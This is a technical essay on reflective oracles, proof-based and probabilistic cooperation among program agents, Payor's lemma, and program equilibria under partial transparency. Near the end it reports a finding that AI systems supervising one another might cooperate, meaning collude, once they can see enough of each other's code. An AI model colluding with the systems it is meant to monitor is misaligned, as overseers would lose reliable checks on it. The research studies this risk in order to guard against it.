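A program L queries the oracle about whether L will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, L always outputs 0, which breaks the second rule. If the oracle always answers 0, L always outputs 1, which breaks the first. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability ½, L also outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the rules allow either answer.

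No other mixture works for L. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.4, L would output 1 with probability 0.6, and the first rule would require the oracle to answer 1 every time. The right mixture depends on the threshold. If L's query used a threshold of 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that L would output 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

### Why such an oracle exists

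The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as did the proof for the probabilistic reflection principle. It treats every partial run of a program as a separate program.

1. Describe a candidate by two lists. One gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for each program, a value meant to be the probability that it outputs 1.
2. Revise the answers using the values. The new answer to (M, p) is 1 if M's value is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.
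3. Revise the values by running each program for one step. If the program halts with 0 or 1, that is its new value. If it tosses a coin, its new value is the average of the old values of the two programs it could turn into. If it consults the oracle, the average uses the old answer probabilities as weights.
4. The permitted revisions of a candidate always form a non-empty convex set, and they have no sudden breaks because the inequalities in step 2 are strict. By Kakutani's theorem, some candidate is a permitted revision of itself.
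5. In that candidate, each program's value is at least its probability of outputting 1 and at most its probability of not outputting 0. The answers therefore obey both rules.

The proof does not show how to find the oracle. However, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers for a finite set of programs that consult it a limited number of times and only about one another. A modeller can therefore compute small cases with any method for finding equilibria.

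### Matching pennies

An agent with such an oracle can maximise its expected payoff in an environment that contains other agents like it. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that runs the environment once with each action, gets payoffs u₁ and u₀, and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½ and takes the answer as its action. This avoids an infinite regress because the agents inside the environment also make one query each and never run one another.

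In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins otherwise. A win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0. Action 1 is heads, which player 1 shows with probability x and player 2 with probability y.

1. Player 1 wins with probability y if it shows heads and 1 − y if it shows tails. Its program E outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y, so player 1 in effect asks whether y is above ½.
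2. By the same calculation, player 2 asks whether 1 − x is above ½.
3. If y is above ½, player 1 always shows heads. Player 2 then always shows tails, so y is 0, a contradiction.
4. If y is below ½, player 1 always shows tails. Player 2 then always shows heads, so y is 1, again a contradiction.
5. So y is ½. Player 2 randomises only if its own query is borderline, so x is ½ as well.

Modal agents have no equilibrium in this game because they cannot randomise. Here the randomness comes from the oracle's borderline answers.

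Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many actions, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if the payoffs are rational numbers, every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. An opponent here is part of the environment program, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the situation.

### Why these agents defect

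In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these agents defect, even if they have identical code. Dividing the payoffs by 4 and adding ¼ puts them between 0 and 1. Defecting then gives a payoff ¼ higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If action 1 is cooperation, E outputs 1 with probability (−¼ + 1)/2 = 3/8. This is below ½, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent defects. Both agents get 0 in the original payoffs, while two FairBots would get 2 each.

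The difference comes from how the agent evaluates an action it might not take. To evaluate cooperating, it replaces its own output with C and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. The opponent still consults the oracle about the agent's original program, so the opponent's probability of cooperating does not change. This is causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. FairBot instead cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, so an opponent that switches to defection loses FairBot's cooperation.

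Agents that use the oracle can still cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose such an agent thinks that, whichever move it makes, its opponent will make the same one with probability s. Cooperating is then worth 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1 on average and defecting is worth 3(1 − s), so the agent cooperates when s exceeds two thirds, as it does against an exact copy, where s is 1.

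These agents don't need to see the opponent's code, so they can be used in more situations than FairBot. Unlike FairBot, they can be exploited, since an agent that overestimates its similarity to its opponent will cooperate with a defector. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours similarity, because a world containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents.

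### Learning an unknown opponent

The agents in matching pennies knew each other's programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer instead studied players who repeat a known game forever and have to learn each other's strategies. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth and every player plays a best response to their beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

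Even a small grain of truth is enough to make the player's prediction errors shrink toward zero. If the opponent's actual strategy has prior weight 1/1,000, the player's overall prediction gives any sequence of moves at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the strategy gives it. If the player's predictions stayed noticeably worse than the strategy's, the ratio of the two probabilities would eventually fall below 1/1,000, which is impossible.

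The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain over the whole class. Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that programs can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy, and it has the required property for these reasons:

- Every program defines a strategy, even if it sometimes runs forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. In the original definition of the oracle, its answers about this program switch from 1 to 0 at some threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. A player can find the threshold by repeated halving and use it as the probability of 1. So one can list the strategies without knowing which programs halt.
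- A program with the oracle can compute a prediction that gives every strategy in the class some weight.
- It can also compute a best response to that prediction. Calculating two expected payoffs more and more precisely never shows that they are exactly equal, but a single query picks the better action, or either one if they tie.

Two of the 2016 paper's three authors also co-wrote *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). Wyeth and colleagues report that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supply the missing construction. According to the forum post announcing the new paper, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, it had not yet appeared in a journal.

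In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has several equilibria. Suppose each player values every round at γ times the one before. Permanent cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting once and facing defection forever after is worth 3, so the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if γ is at least one third. Learners of this kind can therefore end up cooperating, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem does not predict which they reach.

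John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can combine several attractive properties. One is that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy makes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts the tth program on the list will do. Every deterministic program in the class therefore eventually makes a move that this strategy never makes.

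Another difficulty, raised by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that a player in matching pennies randomises only if both actions have exactly equal expected payoffs, and tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle's freedom in answering queries about programs that never halt gives it enough influence on the players' beliefs to make the expected payoffs exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection but makes the equilibrium depend on a very precise adjustment by the oracle.

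### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues describe a match in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win them all. Each player's prior assigns near-certainty to a payoff of 0 forever if the player leaves its sequence, so neither tries anything else or discovers its mistake.

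Thompson sampling avoids this by making the players explore. A player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1 in every computable game. The players need not know at the start that they have opponents. But they learn only about situations that arise, so their plans for other situations may stay poor.

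The same class of hypotheses has uses outside games. Wyeth and colleagues apply it to an agent that is uncertain about its own future moves and predicts them instead of planning. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) considers rules that cover only part of the data, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it". Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if nothing computable generates the odd bits. With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can follow the rule on even bits and copy the predictor's own probabilities on odd bits. The predictor gives this hypothesis some weight, so it cannot keep predicting the even bits worse than the hypothesis does.

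### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit. Their algorithm assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether the answers break a rule. If they don't, it adds another query and rounds more finely. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. A reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers always pass, so the search always has a way to continue, and each choice eventually stops changing. Players who use these approximations can therefore converge to equilibrium strategies without a real oracle, though they can never tell whether an answer is final.

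### When to choose a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles are useful for studying what ideal agents would do if they could predict one another. The model assumes that agents can make such predictions, including about themselves, so it cannot show how they would arrive at them. It also does not represent partial logical knowledge. For a program that computes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, the oracle gives the correct answer immediately, whereas a logical inductor would have to estimate it.

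The oracle's answer can be uninformative for searches that may never end. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in PA and output 1 if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, but the oracle may still answer that the program outputs 1 with probability above 0.9. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide halting in general.

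Many reflective oracles exist, and which one the players use can determine the outcome of a game. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. One oracle makes both choose left, another makes both choose right, and a third makes each choose at random. If one player used the first oracle and the other used the second, both would be certain of a match but receive 0.

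Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Heitzig discusses a similar problem in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), for an oracle whose forecasts influence the events it forecasts. Several forecasts may each come true once announced, so something has to select among them.

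A modeller should therefore check whether a result holds for every reflective oracle or only for some. For example, every reflective oracle produces the even split in a single round of matching pennies, but only some lead agents to meet on the left side of the road.

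## Cooperating on probable rather than proved cooperation

Agents that use a reflective oracle to maximise their own payoffs defect, even against exact copies of themselves. Two FairBots cooperate, but each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. An agent that can estimate probabilities might combine the two approaches and cooperate whenever it assigns its opponent's cooperation a probability above, say, 0.9.

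Bel(x) stands for the sentence P⌜x⌝ > 0.9, which states that the agent gives x a probability above 0.9. If two such agents share the same probabilities, and p and q are the statements that the first and the second cooperate, then p ↔ Bel(q) and q ↔ Bel(p). These are the equations for two FairBots with Bel in place of □. Löb's theorem leaves mutual cooperation as the only possible outcome for the FairBots of Barasz and colleagues, but here there are at least two possible outcomes. If the agents are certain that both will cooperate, both do, and if they are certain that both will defect, both defect.

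### Where Löb's theorem breaks down

Löb's proof relies on combining beliefs. A conclusion that follows from proved premises is also proved, but one that follows from probable premises can be less probable than any of them. Suppose A and B are both true with probability 0.8, A is true and B false with probability 0.1, and both are false with probability 0.1. Then A and A → B each have probability 0.9, but B has only 0.8. In general, two premises that each have probability above c guarantee only that the conclusion has probability above 2c − 1, as Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023).

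Löb's axiom, □(□x → x) → □x, also fails. Suppose an agent gives x a probability of 0.01 and knows that this is below the 0.9 threshold for belief. Then Bel(x) → x is true because Bel(x) is false, and the agent is certain of it. So Bel(Bel(x) → x) is true and Bel(x) is false. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski explains less formally that one can be confident that one's belief about x is accurate and still think x very unlikely.

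Changing the threshold would not help. Any sensible theory of probability proves ¬Bel(⊥), so if Löb's theorem held for Bel, the theory would also prove ⊥.

This helps an agent that wants to trust its own beliefs or those of a successor, because it removes the Löbian obstacle. But it also removes the guarantee that two agents that want to cooperate will do so.

Demski still wants to replace proofs with probabilities, because cooperation by proof can depend on small differences between theories. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with its copy if it checks opponents in PA+1 but defects if it checks them in PA, although someone confident that both theories are sound would not expect the choice to matter much. This criticism applies less to FairBot, since two FairBots can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other.

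### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a relative of Löb's theorem that requires less of □. Payor's lemma states that

if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof has six lines:

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because this is a tautology.
2. By the first two derivability conditions, PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give PA ⊢ □x → x.
5. By the first derivability condition, PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
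6. Steps 3 and 5 give PA ⊢ x.

Löb's proof constructs a self-referential sentence B and uses the third derivability condition, □A → □□A. Payor's proof does neither. Any self-reference is already in x, since an agent's rule can refer to the agent's own behaviour.

One can also check the lemma world by world, as a comment on Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) does. Suppose x is false at some world. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is false there too, so □x is true and x is false at some lower world. The assumption applies at that world as well, so x is false at some world lower still, which contradicts □x being true at the world above it.

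For provability in PA, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. Step 2 shows that □x implies □(□x → x), and Löb's axiom is the converse, so the two are equivalent in GL. The assumption of Payor's lemma is therefore equivalent to □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem. The difference between the assumptions matters only when □ stands for something weaker than proof.

### Cooperation in a group

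Critch uses the lemma to prove that a group of agents cooperates. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the statements that agents 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, and let E be the statement that all three do. Each agent has its own theory, which extends PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in the three theories, and ■x for "all three theories prove x". Suppose PA proves

- □₁(■E → E) → A₁
- □₂(■E → E) → A₂
- □₃(■E → E) → A₃.

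Then PA proves E. If all three theories prove ■E → E, every agent cooperates, so PA ⊢ ■(■E → E) → E. The first two derivability conditions hold for ■ because they hold for each of the three theories, so Payor's lemma applies with E as x.

Each agent therefore checks whether the group would cooperate if there were a proof that it would, and cooperates if so. Critch notes that the agents would also cooperate if each looked for a proof that the other two cooperate, but the argument for this uses Löb's theorem and involves more layers of one agent reasoning about another. He estimates that his approach takes about 6 lines of logic instead of 18.

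The count of 18 includes a proof of Löb's theorem, so the saving is smaller for anyone who can assume the theorem. A shorter argument could still help agents with a limited search. In the comments, Critch conjectures a version of the lemma that tracks short, medium and long proofs, but says he has not written out the calculations precisely.

Another comment on Critch's post describes a possible loophole. If an agent could prove that no proof of E exists, ■E → E would be true because ■E would be false, and the agent would cooperate with a group that wouldn't cooperate. Gödel's second theorem closes this loophole when all the agents use the same theory, since proving that even one sentence is unprovable amounts to proving that the theory is consistent.

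However, Critch's theorem allows agents to use different theories, which can open the loophole. Suppose agent 1 uses PA+1, agent 2 uses PA, and agent 3 is DefectBot.

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it proves ¬E.
2. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that PA does not prove E. It therefore proves ¬■E.
3. So PA+1 proves ■E → E, and agent 1 cooperates with a group that contains a defector.

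Agent 2 cannot carry out step 2, so it defects. DefectBot therefore exploits the agent with the stronger theory. Using a common theory avoids the problem but gives up some of the robustness that makes the theorem attractive.

Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), gives further ways to break the circularity. One is a "loop-cutter" X for an agent A that cooperates once it has a proof of its own cooperation (□A → A). X activates if PA proves that X's activation leads to A, so X ↔ □(X → A).

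1. If X activates, PA proves X → A. By the third derivability condition, PA also proves that it proves this, which means that PA proves X.
2. Combining the two proofs gives □A, and the agent then cooperates. So PA proves X → A.
3. This is what X was waiting for, so X activates and A is true.

But X is a self-referential helper sentence, and step 1 uses the third derivability condition, so this is essentially Löb's proof with a different helper. In two edits, Payor says that the constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than he first thought, and that they do seem better founded, though he has no good account of why.

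### Trust, belief and a decision procedure

Demski compares Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma by calling □x "belief" in x, □x → x "reliability", and □(□x → x) "trust". By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts itself about x believes x. By Payor's lemma, if trust provably implies x, then x is provable.

A designer can use either Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma to bring about a good outcome x. With Löb's theorem, the designer makes belief in x lead to x, as in FairBot. Demski generalizes this into a procedure close to modal UDT. With Payor's lemma, the designer makes trust lead to x. Critch's agents do this, but only for one outcome in a known game, and their rule requires someone to define "cooperate" in advance.

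Demski tries to build a general procedure on Payor's lemma by matching it step by step to the first procedure. The two are closely related for provability, but he does not find a version for probabilities. He is also unsure whether he has drawn the right analogy, and doubts that the result includes Critch's rule as a special case.

A commenter on the same post prefers to call □x → x "hope", because it describes an agent that brings x about once it believes x. This is useful if x is good but fatalistic if x is bad. Two CupodBots with a large search limit illustrate the bad case, since each proves that the other will defect and therefore defects. The commenter compares Payor's condition to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project only if enough others do. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

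### Demski's version for probabilities

Step 2 is the only line in the proof of Payor's lemma that combines beliefs. It needs only the special case where the second belief follows logically from the first, so no probability is lost. Demski's version needs two assumptions about the theory, for all sentences a and b:

- If ⊢ a, then ⊢ P⌜a⌝ = 1.
- If ⊢ a → b, then ⊢ P⌜a⌝ ≤ P⌜b⌝.

If ⊢ a, the first assumption gives ⊢ Bel(a). If ⊢ a → b, the second gives ⊢ Bel(a) → Bel(b), because b is at least as probable as a. Now suppose ⊢ Bel(Bel(x) → x) → x.

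1. ⊢ x → (Bel(x) → x), as before.
2. By the second assumption, ⊢ Bel(x) → Bel(Bel(x) → x).
3. With the supposition, this gives ⊢ Bel(x) → x.
4. By the first assumption, ⊢ Bel(Bel(x) → x).
5. With the supposition again, ⊢ x.

The argument works for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The difference from the opening example is easiest to see when an agent plays its copy. Under the first rule, x ↔ Bel(x), and the agent can consistently give x probability 0. Under the new rule, x ↔ Bel(Bel(x) → x). If the agent gave x probability 0 and knew it, it would be certain of Bel(x) → x and would cooperate, so mutual defection is no longer a stable expectation.

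Demski stresses that this result is not final. The two assumptions are consistent, since one can give every sentence probability 1, but nobody wants such probabilities. He proposes adding that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that P⌜a⌝ + P⌜b⌝ = P⌜a ∧ b⌝ + P⌜a ∨ b⌝. He leaves open whether the four assumptions together are consistent, because they belong to the same theory that the probabilities are about.

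RKf, the theory of type-free probability by Cieśliński and colleagues, is consistent, and Demski's assumptions follow from its rules, so it appears to answer this question. However, RKf cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics and therefore cannot describe an agent that is uncertain about what a program will output.

### The lemma in the 2013 logic

The reflective P of Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues does allow uncertainty about mathematics. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) tries to derive the lemma for this P, assuming that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski objects in the comments that this assumption is false. The sentence U, equivalent to P⌜U⌝ < 1, must have probability 1 but is neither true nor provable.

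Reading "⊢ a" as "a has probability 1" throughout the derivation leaves a gap in the second of Demski's assumptions, though the first causes no problem. Suppose a implies b, and both have probability exactly 0.9. The reflection principle leaves the agent unsure whether each probability is above or below 0.9. The agent can therefore give some probability to "a's probability is above 0.9 and b's is not", even though this is true of no coherent probability function. Kumar treats a probability of exactly 0.9 as though the agent knew that it was not above 0.9.

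This gap can defeat the lemma. Let x ↔ Bel(y), where y is the sentence Bel(x) → x. The reflection principle permits an agent that gives both x and y a probability of exactly 0.9:

- With probability 0.9, the agent takes P⌜y⌝ to be slightly above 0.9. Then x is true, and so is y.
- With probability 0.1, it takes P⌜x⌝ to be slightly above 0.9 and P⌜y⌝ not to be. Then x is false, and so is y.

Here "slightly" means by less than any fraction. The lemma's assumption is true of x by definition, yet x has probability 0.9 instead of 1. In the second case, the probabilities break a law of coherence, since x implies y. So the agent needs to know the rules its probabilities follow as well as their values. Demski had already pointed out that the 2013 paper does not address this.

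The existence proof for the reflective P can probably be adapted to supply this knowledge, although neither Demski nor Kumar gives the argument.

1. Extend PA with axioms stating that P⌜·⌝ is coherent, and with the rule that if a is a theorem, so is P⌜a⌝ = 1. Call the result T.
2. Consider only coherent functions that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. If one interprets the symbol P⌜·⌝ as such a function, all of T's axioms are true.
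3. The point mass on everything true under that interpretation is therefore again a function of the same kind, and it describes the previous one correctly. Kakutani's theorem then gives a function that describes itself, as in the original proof.

Payor's lemma holds for provability in T. The function assigns probability 1 to its own coherence, but not to its satisfying the reflection principle. This is therefore consistent with the earlier result that a reflective P must assign probability 0 to its being coherent and also satisfying the reflection principle.

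Kumar also extends Critch's theorem to agents that demand different amounts of evidence. If the agents' thresholds are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, the inner belief uses 0.95, because a probability above the highest threshold satisfies everyone. He gives each agent its own probabilities, but this step works only if all the agents have the same probabilities, or if "belief" means that every agent's probability is above 0.95. A commenter considers agents that cooperate only with some probability. If each of three agents cooperates with probability above 0.9, all three cooperate with probability above 0.7. The theorem then proves only that the group assigns its own cooperation a probability above 0.7. Demski replies that this result is less closely tied to what the agents do, since the connection depends on their estimates being accurate.

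Kumar later added a note that the framing of his post is "somewhat confused" and that readers should not take it literally, though he stands by some of the intuitions. LessWrong's page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility.

### The defector in the group

Even where the lemma holds, the rule Kumar builds on it has a more serious defect. He describes the rule as a formal version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors". Suppose the rule is "cooperate if Bel(Bel(E) → E)" and one member of the group is DefectBot.

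1. The theory proves that DefectBot defects, so it proves ¬E.
2. Refutable sentences have probability 0, so the theory proves P⌜E⌝ = 0, and therefore ¬Bel(E).
3. It follows that Bel(E) → E, because the condition is false.
4. By Demski's first assumption, the theory proves Bel(Bel(E) → E).
5. The other agents cooperate, and DefectBot exploits them.

This is the same loophole as in Critch's theorem. An agent that reasons in PA is protected because it cannot prove that PA does not prove E. An agent that reasons with probabilities knows that it does not believe E, and this self-knowledge removes the protection as well as the Löbian obstacle.

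A designer could add the condition Bel(E), so that the agent must also expect the group to cooperate. This protects the agent against DefectBot, but it makes mutual defection a consistent outcome again, since agents that are certain of defection then defect. Neither Demski nor Kumar offers a rule that guarantees cooperation among agents that use it and is safe against defectors.

The lemma also requires a proof of each agent's decision rule, so it doesn't apply to an opponent whose code is too long to analyse. Handling such opponents was the main reason for turning to probabilities. Demski's result is therefore narrow. It shows that a threshold below certainty is enough for the agents to cooperate if the theory can prove the basic laws of its probabilities and how the agents decide.

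There seems to be no published theorem about logical inductors that play each other under such rules, but their known properties give some indication of what would happen. Suppose two agents use the same inductor, and each cooperates on day n if the price of "both cooperate on day n" is above 0.9. Prices near 1 and near 0 are both self-fulfilling, so traders have no reason to correct either. The logical induction criterion alone therefore does not seem to determine whether the agents cooperate. Under Kumar's rule, with DefectBot in the group, the price of E approaches 0 and the inductor learns that this price is low. The price of Bel(E) → E then approaches 1, so from some day on the agent always cooperates with DefectBot.

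### Uncertainty about which program one faces

Duclaux and colleagues use probability differently, to represent uncertainty about which program the opponent is. Their programs still search for proofs, but they no longer read the opponent's code. Each program receives a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines which belief each opponent produces. At one extreme the belief identifies the opponent with certainty, and at the other it is the same for every opponent.

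The new version of DupocBot, TauDupocBot, searches for a proof that each program on the list would cooperate if that program knew it was facing TauDupocBot. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof and cooperates if the total is at least α, the "caution parameter". Suppose α is 0.8, and the belief assigns 0.85 to programs that provably cooperate and 0.15 to DefectBot. TauDupocBot cooperates, and if the opponent is DefectBot, it receives −1. TauDupocBot is therefore exploitable, unlike DupocBot, because its proofs about the other programs don't protect it against DefectBot.

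Cooperation in equilibrium depends on whether a player can change a program's behaviour without changing what the opponent sees. Suppose that, for any program and any belief it might receive, each player can find a replacement that looks the same to the opponent and makes whichever move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria then produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, testing a program on known inputs does not deter a player from submitting one that defects on other inputs.

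The experiment uses the same library of eight programs as the population study. With full transparency, the library has fully cooperative equilibria, fully defecting ones, and one mixed equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues then reduce the information about the opponent in two ways. With a behavioural signal, two programs are hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, and with a syntactic signal, they are hard to tell apart if their code is similar. Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They list the equilibria and rerun the population simulations for 101 values of t and nine values of α.

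For each α, full cooperation appears at a threshold and remains available at every higher level of transparency tested:

| Caution α | Signal | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Syntactic | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Behavioural | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Behavioural | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

The change is abrupt. At α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where they cycle without settling. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that when AI systems supervise one another, and cooperation could mean collusion, the designer should control what the systems can learn about each other.

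The exact thresholds apply to one game and eight programs. They also depend on the assumption that a program cannot prove, within its own limit on proof length, that another program's search has failed. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but the shift to it no longer happens at a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always supports at least as much cooperation in other games.

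TauDupocBot is uncertain about which program it faces, but not about what follows from a program's code. An agent could instead have its opponent's full code but be unable to work out what the opponent will do. That agent still needs a probability for the opponent's move, even though its transparency is already 1.
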